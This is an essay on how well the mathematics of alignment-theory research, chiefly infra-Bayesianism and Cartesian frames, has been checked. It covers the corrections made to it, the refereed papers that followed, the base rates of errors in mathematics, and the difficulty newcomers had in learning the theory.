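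The most serious finding about correctness came from Wentworth himself. In a 2022 update on his plans, he had mentioned a proof of the claim about simple distributions. He told the reviewers privately that the proof did not work and that he now thought there was an 80% chance that the claim itself was false. Anyone who had read only the update could have kept relying on the proof. The other problems were gaps rather than errors, which is also what Greiffenhagen's editors said referees usually find.

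Wentworth accepted much of the criticism in a public reply. He agreed that "basically proven" was too strong and wrote that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time". He had assumed, based on intuitions from physics, that information which survives over long distances must have a small summary, but he now thought this was arguably false in general. He defended his informal style, arguing that when nobody knows the right formal definitions yet, one should sketch an argument at the level one does understand. Another researcher, who had studied the same work the year before, was harsher and called Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming".

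Later work returned to some of the weak points. The *Natural abstractions* entry in Shallow Review, a directory of alignment research, lists *Natural Latents*, a paper by Wentworth and David Lorell about the kind of hidden variable for which the reviewers had found only an informal argument. It also lists a paper on a related subject that Lang, one of the reviewers, has since written with Garrabrant and others in the field. Nobody seems to have recorded which gaps from the 2023 list these papers closed, or whether anyone replaced the failed proof.

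## What did papers and peer review add?

No journal or conference seems to have refereed any work on infra-Bayesianism before Matolcsi complained in 2023 that it had few theorems about agents. The project has since produced three refereed papers, all about learning. Kosoy wrote two of them alone and one with Appel.

### Bandits with a set of distributions on each arm

The first paper, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025), began as Kosoy's master's thesis, which she announced in May 2024 in *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*. She submitted an abridged version to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* that November and revised it in April 2025, and the journal published it in July. The paper starts from the usual row of slot machines but gives each arm a set of probability distributions over outcomes. Each round, the learner picks an arm and an adversary picks any distribution from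 that arm's set. The learner knows only a class of hypotheses about these sets. Its regret is the gap between its reward and what it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets.

Suppose arm A pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9, and arm B with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. Someone who knew only these ranges could guarantee an average of 0.5 a round by playing B. A learner that settles on B therefore has no regret on this hypothesis, even if A pays 90% of the time. But if the class also contains the hypothesis that A pays at least 80% of the time, that hypothesis is true as well, and a learner with low regret on every hypothesis has to average close to 0.8 or better. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on how rich the class is, as Matolcsi also concluded about laws.

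In the linear version of the problem, each hypothesis is a point in a space of Z dimensions, and W linear equations determine which distributions it allows on each arm. Kosoy proved that regret over T rounds grows no faster than

Z² × (1/s + 1) × R × √(WT),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The numbers s and R depend on the geometry of the equations (s, for example, measures the angle at which their solutions meet the edge of the set of all distributions), and neither has a counterpart in the classical theory of linear bandits. The number of arms doesn't appear in the bound. Total regret grows like √T, so the average per round falls to a tenth when the learner plays a hundred times as long.

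Kosoy called the work a "toy-model test" that infra-Bayesian learning doesn't need unmanageable amounts of data. Nobody has yet found an efficient algorithm for it, which she puts down to nobody having got around to it. She left "infra-Bayesian" out of the title because the bound holds for the worst hypothesis in the class and uses no prior, so it isn't Bayesian in any interesting sense.

### A general theory of regret

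*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) is much broader in scope. It appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), one of the main venues for this kind of mathematics. Its models assign each action a convex set of distributions over observations. An action can be a whole plan for an episode, so the framework includes episodic reinforcement learning as well as bandits.

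Appel and Kosoy extended a theory by Dylan Foster, Noah Golowich and Yanjun Han. The theory's central quantity is the decision-estimation coefficient. A learner has an estimate of its environment, but some other models would produce almost the same data. If the learner's action is bad under one of those models, it loses reward without finding out why. The coefficient measures how large that loss can be when the learner chooses its actions as well as possible.

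With sets of distributions, "almost the same data" stops being symmetric. If one hypothesis puts a coin's chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 and another puts it between 0.45 and 0.55, the first can produce anything the second can, but not the other way round. They therefore used a one-way distance from a set Ψ to a set Φ,

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν),

which is 0 whenever Ψ lies inside Φ. Their main theorem bounds the regret of a particular algorithm over T rounds:

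regret ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ.

Here dec(ε) is their version of the coefficient, and ε shrinks as the estimates become more accurate. α limits the total amount by which the estimates overstate the rewards, and δ is a small allowance for the chance that the estimates fail.

The classical theory needs no separate α because accurate estimates there are never very optimistic, but here they can be. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7, the arm actually pays 0.8 and the estimate is 0.9. The estimate is consistent with the hypothesis but too high. To prevent this, Appel and Kosoy built an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis is a bettor, and an extra pessimistic bettor profits whenever predicted rewards exceed real ones. The algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth never changes, so no bettor can keep profiting, and the estimates can't remain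 too optimistic for long. They cite a 2017 conference paper on logical uncertainty by Garrabrant and others as one source of this idea, so the proof drew on some older agent foundations work.

Their upper and lower bounds don't match. For example, if the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the theorems put the regret between T^(1/2) and T^(3/4), leaving aside the regret from estimation. But together the bounds largely determine which classes can be learned at a reasonable rate, meaning that regret grows like T raised to a power below 1.

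They also applied the theory to two problems with known bounds. For robust linear bandits, they replaced Z² in Kosoy's earlier bound with Z, which matches the classical theory. The other problem has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, and an adversary picks each transition from a permitted set. The best earlier bound over T episodes was H² × (SAT²)^(1/3), and theirs is H × √(S³AT). The extra factor of H in the earlier bound comes from a different assumption about the size of the rewards. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is better only when T exceeds S⁷ × A, which is 20 million episodes for 10 states and 2 actions. The result improves the theory, but the algorithm is also inefficient to run, so it is not yet a practical choice.

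The improvement from Z² to Z is also evidence that the earlier result was correct. Greiffenhagen's editors said that mistakes tend to surface when someone proves a result another way, and the second proof used a different method. If the new bound is right, regret as low as the old theorem's bound is achievable, even if the original proof contains a mistake. The evidence would be stronger if someone other than Kosoy and a close collaborator had written the second proof.

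### Predicting with sets of labels

The latest of the three, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2026), is in the COLT proceedings for 2026 and drops probabilities. For example, a learner sees part of a Python file and has to name the symbols that could come next. After "2=" only a second "=" is legal, but after "2==" many symbols are. The learner makes a mistake if it leaves out the actual next symbol or names one that the true rule forbids. Without the second condition, it could avoid mistakes by naming every symbol.

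Kosoy proved that every class of rules falls into one of three groups, depending on whether the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds stays bounded, grows roughly like √N or grows in proportion to N. Two measures of a class's complexity determine its group.

Like infra-Bayesianism, ambiguous online learning uses hypotheses that each describe only part of what will happen, but it is a different theory. It has no rewards, and the true rule must belong to the hypothesis class. Kosoy called it her "first rigorous foray into compositional learning theory", a separate part of her research agenda, in her LessWrong announcement, *Paper: Ambiguous Online Learning*. According to her profile, she is now a PhD student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel, so she has academic colleagues who can judge this kind of result.

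### What is still only on the forum

None of these papers is a refereed version of the 2020 sequence. Their main theorems are new and start from sets of ordinary probability distributions (credal sets), without the constant b that the sequence attaches to each measure. When she announced her thesis, Kosoy called extending the work to hypotheses with such constants an open question, and said she had left it out because motivating it would take too much background. The referees therefore didn't have to approve the duality theorem or the update rule.

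In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) programmed an agent that stores its beliefs as a short list of pairs (m, b) and updates them by the rule from the posts. The update turns each pair into one new pair, so the list never has to grow. With one pair per hypothesis and ordinary weights on the hypotheses, the program reduces to Bayes' rule, which they treated as a sanity check. The agent also took one box in Newcomb's problem. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of classical learners, which is not surprising, since it chooses actions by their worst case and the classical learners don't.

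Aryal and fourteen colleagues, who did not include Kosoy or Appel, worked together through SPAR, a programme that pairs people new to AI safety research with mentors. Their examples are small enough that a serious error in the update rule would probably have shown up. But they took the general theory from the posts, including the fact that only minimal points affect the worst case, and did not try to prove it again. The paper was for a workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference, and workshops usually review less strictly than conferences or journals.

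| Part of the theory | Publication beyond the forum |
|---|---|
| Judging an action by the worst case over a set of distributions | Refereed papers by Kosoy and by Appel and Kosoy |
| Regret bounds for learners with such hypotheses | The same papers, with new theorems |
| The constant b and the update rule | Used by Aryal and colleagues in a workshop paper |
| The duality theorem | None known |
| The Nirvana trick and the theorems on causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses | None known |
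| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | None known |

The decision theory is probably the biggest omission. Appel and Kosoy motivate their framework with a household robot, a self-driving car and a stock portfolio, and Newcomb's problem has no role in their main argument. Physicalism is in three posts from 30 November 2021, two of which contain only proofs. So the part of the project that Matolcsi criticised most severely is also among the least refereed.

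### The same mathematics under other names

Referees for a learning theory conference know the literature on bandits and reinforcement learning, so their acceptance of the papers is good evidence that the regret bounds are new. It is only weak evidence for Kosoy and Appel's 2020 claims that the constant b and the update rule were new, because the refereed papers use neither, so referees had no reason to search for earlier versions of them.

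Kosoy's account of the earlier bounds shows that a relevant theorem can easily come from a neighbouring field. She wrote that before her thesis, the most interesting regret analysis for infra-Bayesian learners was by Tian and colleagues. It was one of the best results available when Matolcsi went looking for theorems about infra-Bayesian agents, though their 2021 paper was about learning in games against other players, not infra-Bayesianism. The analysis still applies because an environment in which an adversary picks each transition from a permitted set is equivalent to a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

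The closest established field is robust reinforcement learning, in which an agent also prepares for the worst model in a set. Appel and Kosoy explain that most of that work assumes the agent trains in a simulator and that the real world lies within some fixed distance of it. Their agent has no simulator and must learn from the world itself. They found one earlier paper with the same kind of training, and regard its setting as a very narrow special case of theirs.

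The decision rule is much older. Economists call it maxmin expected utility, and in imprecise probability the worst-case expectation is called a "lower prevision", which Peter Walley developed at length in a 1991 book. The wiki nLab describes infradistributions as a generalisation of credal sets, which in turn generalise probability distributions. Aryal and colleagues also single out the constant b as the difference between infradistributions and ordinary credal sets. If they are right, the refereed papers leave out the most distinctive mathematical idea in the sequence.

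### Cartesian frames for philosophers

The paper version of Cartesian frames is much closer to the original posts. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "a fragment" of the framework. It repeats the definitions of frames, morphisms and equivalence, then concentrates on subagents and on moving between coarse and detailed descriptions of the world. Its outline has no section on observation or time, so the theorem that agents can't observe what they control is not among its main subjects. The 2021 version is a preprint, so its publication doesn't show that a referee approved it.

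The paper does more to check the theory's novelty and relevance than its correctness. Two of its authors came to the theory from outside and connected it to problems that philosophers already had, including Leonard Savage's problem of small worlds. People make decisions using a simplified picture of their situation, and it isn't clear why the best act in that picture should still be best in a more detailed one. Cartesian frames offer a way to state this question precisely because they have an operation that merges detailed worlds into coarser ones and carries the agent's options along.

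Another problem is whether rational individuals can form an irrational group. Some earlier work counted a group as rational if all its members succeeded, and gave the group no actions of its own. In a Cartesian frame, the group has its own options, which can differ from those of its members, so the same standard of rationality can apply to both. Garrabrant and his coauthors wrote the paper mainly to introduce the tools. They expect the framework to be useful for both problems, but don't claim to have solved either.

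Garrabrant's next theory, finite factored sets, took a similar route. He published it in 2021 as a way to infer the order of events from how a set of possible worlds splits into independent factors. He later developed it in a paper on factored space models with several coauthors, including Leon Lang, who had helped check Wentworth's proofs. That experience made Lang a valuable coauthor, but as a coauthor he was no longer an outside expert on the theory.

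### Could a journal referee a whole sequence?

Long papers can pass peer review. Kosoy's bandit paper takes up 75 pages of the journal, and her paper with Appel takes up 83 pages of the conference proceedings. But in the comments under *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, the forum announcement of the second paper, an author told a reader that the first 13 pages explain all the results and "the rest is just proofs". Referees rarely read line by line, so it is quite possible that none of them worked through the remaining 70 pages.

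These papers were also easier to judge than the sequence would be. Each states a problem that specialists recognise, and a referee can see immediately that Z is better than Z². The sequence's nine conditions on a belief function have no earlier result to be compared with, so a referee would have to decide whether the definitions are worth having before spending weeks on the proofs.

A commenter under the bandit announcement on the Alignment Forum blamed the field's habits for some of the missing review. In the commenter's experience, much good safety research never reaches academics who have done closely related work, partly because researchers lack guidance on getting it into suitable journals. Kosoy avoided this problem by writing about credal sets and zero-sum games, which learning theorists already understood.

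The Alignment Journal could suit the rest of the theory better, since its referees would need less persuading that the questions matter. The journal is so new that there is little evidence yet of how it would handle a manuscript as long as a sequence. Kosoy is an editor there, so someone else would have to choose the referees for her work, from the same very small group of people who can follow it.

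## How far does thin checking lower the credibility of the results?

Refereed theorems can be wrong too, so a forum sequence should be compared with their actual error rate. *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2022), gives one small count. It uses 84 reviews that the algebraist George Bergman wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*, which covers papers after publication. Bergman read the papers carefully, unlike most of its reviewers. Lamport judged that 28 of the reviews, a third, reported a serious error, meaning a false statement that the author believed and could not easily correct. In 11 of the 28, or about one in eight of all the papers, the result itself was wrong.

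All 84 papers were in Bergman's own field, ring theory, and Lamport decided which mistakes were serious. Bergman may also have missed some errors, which would make the true rate higher. Lamport himself had misquoted the count, telling audiences that a third of refereed papers contain incorrect theorems. Lamport (2019), in *Errors in Proofs*, apologised and explained that he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems.

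A much larger count, by Rivin (2025) in *From Euler to Today*, is harder to trust. He used an automated system to look for errors in tens of thousands of mathematics papers. In the abstract he gives error rates of 6.5% for geometric topology and 0% for category theory, but in the conclusion he gives 3.6% and 6.1%. The samples differ, and any such rate also depends on how often the system is right when it reports an error.

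### Why the damage may be small

The proofs in both sequences are public and use standard tools. Kosoy and Appel expected their first three theorems to be special cases of known results in convex analysis, which makes a serious mistake in those theorems less likely.

Many errors in mathematics are also repairable. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes translating 50 theorem statements from one of the subject's most prestigious journals into a formal language and using AI systems to search them for mistakes. In seven of the 50 papers, the theorem was false as printed because an assumption was missing. Referees had passed all seven, but most of the missing assumptions were trivial, like the condition that Garrabrant had to add for agents with no options, and were not a reason to abandon a theory.

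Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy also kept reworking infra-Bayesianism. They say the sequence began as a plan to summarise Kosoy's scattered posts on "incomplete models", but as they worked through the details, they found that the idea didn't really work. Kosoy then found a more general theory that included the earlier ideas as special cases. So the two had caught a serious problem before the first post went up.

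Appel later reported that the Nirvana trick now follows from the mathematics, which is another good sign. A rule that someone adds by hand to get the right answer may fail in cases they did not consider, but if it also follows from a general construction, there are two separate reasons to expect it to work. However, Appel is reporting on his own theory, and a natural construction can have a faulty proof.

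The authors were sometimes critical of the trick too. A reader asked about Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which a driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him afterwards. The author replied with an example in which the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time. Surviving is worth 0.5 to the traveller if she keeps her money and 0.4 if she pays, and dying is worth 0. The author then weighted each outcome by the traveller's chance of being rescued.

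| | Driver predicted that she would pay | Driver predicted that she would not |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.01 × Nirvana |
| She refuses | 0.99 × Nirvana | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 |

If Nirvana is worth 100, paying has a worst case of 0.396 and refusing has a worst case of 0.005, so the agent should clearly pay. If Nirvana is worth only 1, the worst case of paying falls to 0.01. The agent still pays, but the author warned that small changes to such a problem could make it choose wrongly. This example came from one of the theory's own authors, although a hostile reader could have used it against the theory.

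Some of the results also have a second proof. The newer introduction that Kosoy and Appel recommend includes proofs of two results from the original proof posts, for the simpler case where hypotheses are made of ordinary probability distributions. The first result is that an optimal policy exists for any prior, and the second is that such a policy learns every hypothesis in a learnable class if the prior gives each one some weight. The new proof of the second result shares an equation with the original and then proceeds differently. Kosoy commented on a draft, so this was not an outside check, but someone other than the original authors had to reconstruct the arguments.

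### Corrections to the infra-Bayesianism posts

The most instructive correction concerns Proposition 1 of the first main post. According to the proposition, for any continuous payoff function f, the value m(f) + b of a pair (m, b) is never negative on sa-measures and depends continuously on the pair. A reader pointed out that continuity fails under the Kantorovich-Rubinstein metric, which the post used at the time, when f is the cube root function on the interval from 0 to 1.

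To see why it works, we can take a measure with +10 at the point 0.001 and −10 at 0. The metric multiplies the amount by the distance between the points, so this measure has size 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. Its payoff is 10 × 0.1 = 1, because the cube root of 0.001 is 0.1. If we instead put +100 at 0.000001 and −100 at 0, the size drops to 0.0001 but the payoff is still 1. We can continue until the measure is as close to zero as we like while the payoff stays at 1, so the payoff does not depend continuously on the measure.

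The reader added that the proposition should still hold for sa-measures alone. In an sa-measure, the constant b has to offset the negative amount, so the two measures above need constants of at least 10 and 100. The constants grow without limit, so the pairs do not approach zero.

Kosoy and Appel later adopted weak convergence, under which measures converge when the expected value of every continuous payoff converges. This makes the disputed part of Proposition 1 true almost by definition. The repair was easy, but the proposition is among the first results in the theory, and the post relies on it to justify enlarging a set of pairs without changing the set's worst-case values.

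The other known problems range from a failed theory to a slip in notation.

| Problem | How serious it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's earlier theory of incomplete models | The idea did not work as planned | The authors replaced it before publishing the sequence |
| Proposition 1 of the first main post | False as stated, but probably true where the theory needs it | The authors changed the notion of convergence |
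| The topology section in the later collection by Vanessa and Diffractor | Some results were wrong or about the wrong topology | The authors replaced the section |
| Theorem 5 of the first main post says that a function has real values, then sets some of them to −∞ | A slip in notation | The slip is still there |
| An unusual sign convention for the negative part of a measure | Confusing but consistent | An author agreed that it should probably change, but it has not |

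The small problems remain partly because the proof pages were extremely slow to edit, as an author explained when a reader raised the sign convention.

None of these corrections shows that a main theorem of the 2020 sequence is false, and no other known error has overturned the theory, which counts in its favour. But the reader who disproved Proposition 1 reported three other mistakes in the same comment, two of them in the opening sections of the post. If one careful reader found that many so early, there are probably more in the later proofs, which fewer people have checked.

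### Why the damage may be large

Mathematicians gain confidence in a published proof only when others check it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) described how this happens in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. An author explains the proof to colleagues and circulates a draft. If referees accept it and readers believe it, some readers restate it in their own terms, find other proofs, generalise it or use it in another field. People could find an error at any of these stages, so a theorem that gets through them all is much more credible than one that has only been published.

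The three computer scientists argued that formal verification of software would fail because nobody would discuss its unreadable proofs. *Letter to the Editor*, a reply in the same journal, disputed their conclusions about software. Their account of mathematics doesn't depend on those conclusions, and it is a reasonable list of what infra-Bayesianism mostly lacks. The researchers who developed infra-Bayesianism have restated and generalised their own results, but few other people have.

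De Millo and colleagues also thought that a result needing a lot of elaborate machinery is unlikely ever to get much scrutiny, because readers choose simple and attractive theorems. They cite Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, and add that most get ignored. The theorems about belief functions, with their nine conditions, are complicated in this way. A difficult idea can still succeed. Hardly anyone understood Paul Cohen's method of forcing when he introduced it in set theory in the 1960s, but others connected it to more familiar ideas, and by 1979 graduate students studied it routinely.

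Even in published work with interested readers, a fatal error can go unnoticed for years. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. The theorem was true, but nobody proved it until 1976.

A more recent case is closer to infra-Bayesianism because the argument was new and technical. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied a paper by Vladimir Voevodsky in seminars and used it in their work. In 1999 and 2000 he lectured on the subject while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma contained a mistake. He could not save the lemma, but he found a weaker one that was enough for all the applications, and published a corrected argument in 2006. Nautilus, a science magazine, quotes him as saying that a technical argument by a trusted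 author, if it resembles arguments known to be correct, is "hardly ever checked in detail". He put off a new project because he feared he might make another mistake and nobody would notice.

Voevodsky's error could be fixed, which supports the optimistic case. But finding it required someone of Deligne's ability to check every step, and there is no record of anyone outside the project doing the same for infra-Bayesianism.

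It also helps to have a hostile reader, someone who would be pleased to find a mistake. Matolcsi was critical, but he tested few of the proofs. Even hostile readers can miss mistakes, though. De Millo and colleagues describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who announced contradictory results about the same object, so one of their proofs had to be wrong. The groups exchanged proofs, and each had a strong reason to look for a mistake in the other's, but neither found one. The American result became more credible only when a third group proved it separately.

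An undetected error does more harm in a long chain of results, because later results can depend on it. In Bergman's first 51 reviews, Lamport found eight papers with false results, and two of the eight were wrong because they relied on other papers that Bergman had found to be wrong. Those two could have relied on different papers, but everything in infra-Bayesianism builds on the same few definitions, and the later collection alone has at least 52 propositions.

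Kosoy and Appel also chose the definitions that they proved theorems about. By one author's account, they changed their minds about three times over which pairs to add when they enlarge a set, because they kept finding results that worked better with another choice. Mathematicians often revise their work this way. They restated Euler's formula for the corners, edges and faces of a solid for almost two hundred years before it reached its present form, but many of those changes were responses to counterexamples from other people. Authors who work mostly alone can save a failing theorem by adding a condition, and there may be nobody to ask whether it excludes the cases that mattered. The resulting proof can still be valid, so this threatens the relevance of the results more than their correctness.

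### How much would a few more readers help?

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly small doubts add up. Suppose that a theorem relies on ten lemmas and that each has a 98% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

One author's errors are probably not independent, since a single misunderstanding can affect several lemmas. The chance that every lemma is correct would be 98% if errors always occurred together and 80% if they never did. The chance is lower for longer chains, falling to 36% for fifty lemmas with independent errors.

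This assumes that every error is fatal. In Lamport's data, about four in ten papers with serious errors had a wrong result. If the same share of errors in lemmas were fatal, each lemma would have a 0.8% chance of a fatal error, and a theorem with ten lemmas would have a 92% chance of having none.

Now suppose that a result starts with an 80% chance of being right, and that an independent reader who works through the whole proof would catch a fatal error half the time. A correct result always gets a clean reading and a wrong one gets it half the time. After one clean reading, the chance that the result is right is

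0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89.

After three, the 0.5 becomes 0.5³ = 0.125, and the chance is about 97%.

Checks by readers close to the authors add less credibility. Suppose half of all possible fatal errors are in steps that seem obvious to both the authors and these readers, so none of these readers would notice the errors. Suppose also that each reader has a 50% chance of catching any other fatal error.

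| Clean readings | Independent readers | Readers close to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| One | 89% | 84% |
| Three | 97% | 88% |
| Any number | Approaches 100% | Never above 89% |

With these numbers, no amount of checking by close readers can do more than a single independent reader does.

The lack of reported errors is even weaker evidence. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that an independent expert has read the whole proof, and such a reader would catch and report a fatal error half the time. If the proof had a fatal error, there would then be only a 5% chance that we would have heard about it. Having heard of none raises the probability that the proof has no fatal error from 80% to just under 81%. Years without a reported error would be reassuring for a theory with many expert readers, but they are very weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism.

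Nobody can measure these probabilities for the real sequences, but some results deserve more trust than others. The decomposition theorem for Cartesian frames has a formal proof, so the lack of referees hardly matters. The duality theorem and the update rule of infra-Bayesianism are probably right too, because they are close to standard mathematics, more people have read the post that contains them, and Aryal and colleagues got sensible results when they programmed the update. The theorems that convert acausal hypotheses with Nirvana and surmeasures deserve much more caution. They come at the end of a long chain of results, and no independent reader is known to have checked them, so anyone who wants to build on one should work through its proof first.

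All these percentages are about whether the proofs are correct. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that a theory's definitions capture what matters about real agents, whether or not its proofs are valid. If the proofs have an 80% chance of being right, the chance of a result that is both correct and relevant is 24%. If three independent experts read the proofs and found no errors, that chance would rise to 29%, and a flawless formal proof would raise it to 30%. Only a better case for the definitions could raise it further.

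## What did thin checking mean for newcomers?

To build on a theory, a newcomer has to learn it and decide which of its results to rely on. In established subjects a textbook helps with both, since a theorem has usually held up through years of use before it appears in one. Infra-Bayesianism had only the posts, and from January 2021 several people tried to write easier explanations.

Adam Shimi's *Unwrapped* came first. He thought Diffractor and Kosoy were very good at giving the intuition behind each idea. He blamed the difficulty on the theory's complexity, the dense textbook style, and links to earlier research that they left implicit or mentioned only briefly. He knew too little measure theory and functional analysis to follow everything without constantly looking things up, and even then he had trouble with the more abstract parts.

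His most useful simplification was to assume that there are only finitely many outcomes. Take the coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Each pair (m, b) is now three numbers, and the extreme cases are (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.4, 0). A ticket that pays 1 on heads becomes (1, 0, 1), where the final 1 includes the constant b. If we multiply matching entries and add, we get 0.4 and 0.6, so the worst case is 0.4. This takes only linear algebra, with no topology. It also rules out the counterexample to Proposition 1 of the first main post, which needs outcomes that are arbitrarily close together. Someone who learns the theory this way therefore doesn't encounter the mistake or test the general theorems.

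Two months later, newcomers could listen to Filan's interview of Kosoy. Filan hoped it would give people context for the sequence and didn't intend it as a substitute for reading the sequence.

### The search for someone to explain the theory

These explanations had not solved the problem by March 2022, when Abram Demski's *Job Offering* (2022) advertised for someone to help communicate infra-Bayesianism. He had talked to several people who "bounced off" the existing write-ups, and was tempted to conclude that nearly everyone did. Demski considered the theory very promising, so he was motivated to learn it. He had carefully worked through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but he still couldn't confidently use the theory in his own work.

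Some readers who replied were unsure what the theory was about. One had "read" four posts before giving up, then searched for videos of conference talks on inframeasure theory. Only after finding none did this reader realise that the posts were original research and not a report on a mature subject. The reader's best guess was that the theory applied Bayesian reasoning to a space of Bayesian agents, which is wrong. A commenter with a background in mathematics had also given up, and said that without already knowing what the theory was about, it wasn't clear that learning it was worth the time. The commenter suggested that good pay might persuade such people to learn it.

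The advertisement also reached some mathematicians outside the field when Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, passed it on to a chat server for category theorists. Rogers explained that only a few people could currently follow frameworks like this one, and hoped that category theorists might spot flaws in the abstractions. That would have been a step towards outside checking, but nobody on the server seems to have reported a flaw.

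Someone later asked under the advertisement whether it had led to a hire who went on to produce anything. The whole answer was "Yes".

The same thread contains a correction that newcomers could easily miss. Kosoy and Appel had presented their update rule as new in 2020, but one of the theory's authors wrote in a reply to Demski's advertisement that the correct rule "actually does appear in the literature", in a 1993 paper by Gilboa and Schmeidler. Those two had described beliefs as rankings of actions, without a-measures, but their result was equivalent. The author now saw the main novelty in combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory.

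One of the sequence's claims to novelty was wrong, and the correction appeared below a job advertisement. Two groups had arrived at the same rule independently, which is some evidence that the rule is correct. The author also doubted that a nice update rule was necessary, and thought that good learning algorithms mattered more in practice. A newcomer who worked through the sequence in order would have spent weeks on the update rule before reaching any learning theory.

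### Exercises and videos

Appel thought that reading helped only up to a point, and that people had to prove things themselves before they could use the theory. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) therefore leads the reader through inventing a version of the duality theorem.

With a single outcome, the idea can be drawn as a graph. A payoff is a number x, and a pair (m, b) is the straight line mx + b. The pairs (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.2) give two lines that cross at x = 0.4, so the worst-case value is x up to that point and 0.5x + 0.2 after it. Its graph never falls, is not below 0 at x = 0, and gets less steep as x grows. In early exercises, the reader has to show the converse, that any graph with these properties and a slope of at most 1 is the lower edge of all the straight lines that never go below it. Each of those lines is a pair, so the reader has recovered a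 set of pairs from its worst-case values. The real difficulty comes in later exercises, which replace the number x with a payoff function on a possibly infinite space.

People did work through the problems. One reader posted solutions under *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, proving the single-outcome version in full but only part of the general problem, because the rest didn't seem likely to teach much more. A second reader posted complete solutions on a blog and asked people to "nitpick them to death". Others corrected the exercise sheet, which had omitted a condition from the definition of a vector space.

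But the sheet covers the duality theorem, which was already among the safest results. Appel admitted that it was "a bit distant" from much of the later work. There was no such sheet at the time for the decision theory, where readers like these were needed far more.

Jack Parker and Connall Garrod, who had helped to polish the exercises, published a series of introductory videos three weeks later. Appel mentored them through a summer research fellowship. They estimated that they spent a combined 400 hours or so understanding the theory, mostly through the exercises, and another 320 writing, filming and editing the videos. One of Greiffenhagen's referees typically spent eight to ten hours on a paper, so 400 hours would be enough for at least forty referee reports.

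But those hours produced an explanation rather than a report on the proofs. Kosoy, an author, checked the four most relevant videos for accuracy against her own understanding. In an outside review, an outsider would have checked her work.

### The bounty

In March 2023, John Wentworth offered $500 to anyone who could explain infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. Other people added $980. No entry did exactly what he had asked for, but he awarded $1,110 of the $1,480 total to David Matolcsi for a non-technical introduction in which the agent plays against Murphy and has to learn which law limits Murphy's moves.

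Matolcsi's post was the only introduction to infra-Bayesianism Wentworth knew of that used a significantly different conceptual frame from the original, and he thought such a frame was necessary for understanding the theory. After reading it, he had a decent intuitive idea of what the theory did and why. But Matolcsi hadn't connected any of the concepts to the mathematics, so readers could follow a conversation about the theory without being able to test any of its theorems.

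The request also covered the theory's major results, and Matolcsi wrote that he didn't know of many. In the comments he compared the theory with complex analysis. Cauchy's integral formula is a beautiful result about complex functions, but the subject earned its reputation by solving problems people already had, such as proving the prime number theorem. He counted the work on Newcomb's problem as a result that solved an existing problem, but thought people believed there were more such results than there were. A group of young researchers had once written to ask him whether they could combine several competing scientific theories in one infra-Bayesian model.

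Kosoy thought the distinction was fuzzier than that. If the aim is a mathematical theory of agents, a bound for a toy problem may be a necessary step towards a bound that matters, and at some point such bounds become the results people wanted. This is a fair defence of the research, but the young researchers would still have needed someone to tell them which stage it had reached.

### A new introduction in new notation

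The authors now recommend Brittany Gelb's introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. MIRI commissioned it, and Gelb continued it at CORAL, a research group that Kosoy leads.

Her first post, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, motivates the theory with a bet. Omega, a very good predictor, asks Bob one of two yes-or-no questions. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and Bob may decline to bet. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong, which looks like a good deal. But Omega foresees both the truth and Bob's answers, and picks a question that he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob gets both right only a quarter of the time, so his average result is

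0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475,

a loss of about 48 cents per bet. Bob, who is a Bayesian, bets anyway, because he assumes that his answer has no influence on what is true. An infra-Bayesian considers every way in which Omega might choose the question. She finds that any bet loses money in the worst case, and declines. One reader called this the best explanation they had seen.

The second post, *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, stays almost entirely within the classical theory. Gelb defines policies, loss and regret in the conventions she needs later, using the example of a bird that steps on levers that sometimes release seeds. Her readers learn what an agent is trying to do before they reach anything infra-Bayesian, whereas readers of the 2020 sequence had to take in sa-measures before they got to an agent.

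Her conventions differ from those of the 2020 posts in ways that would confuse anyone who moves between the two.

| | 2020 sequence | Gelb's sequence |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent wants | High utility | Low loss |
| Worst case | The minimum over a set | The maximum over a set |
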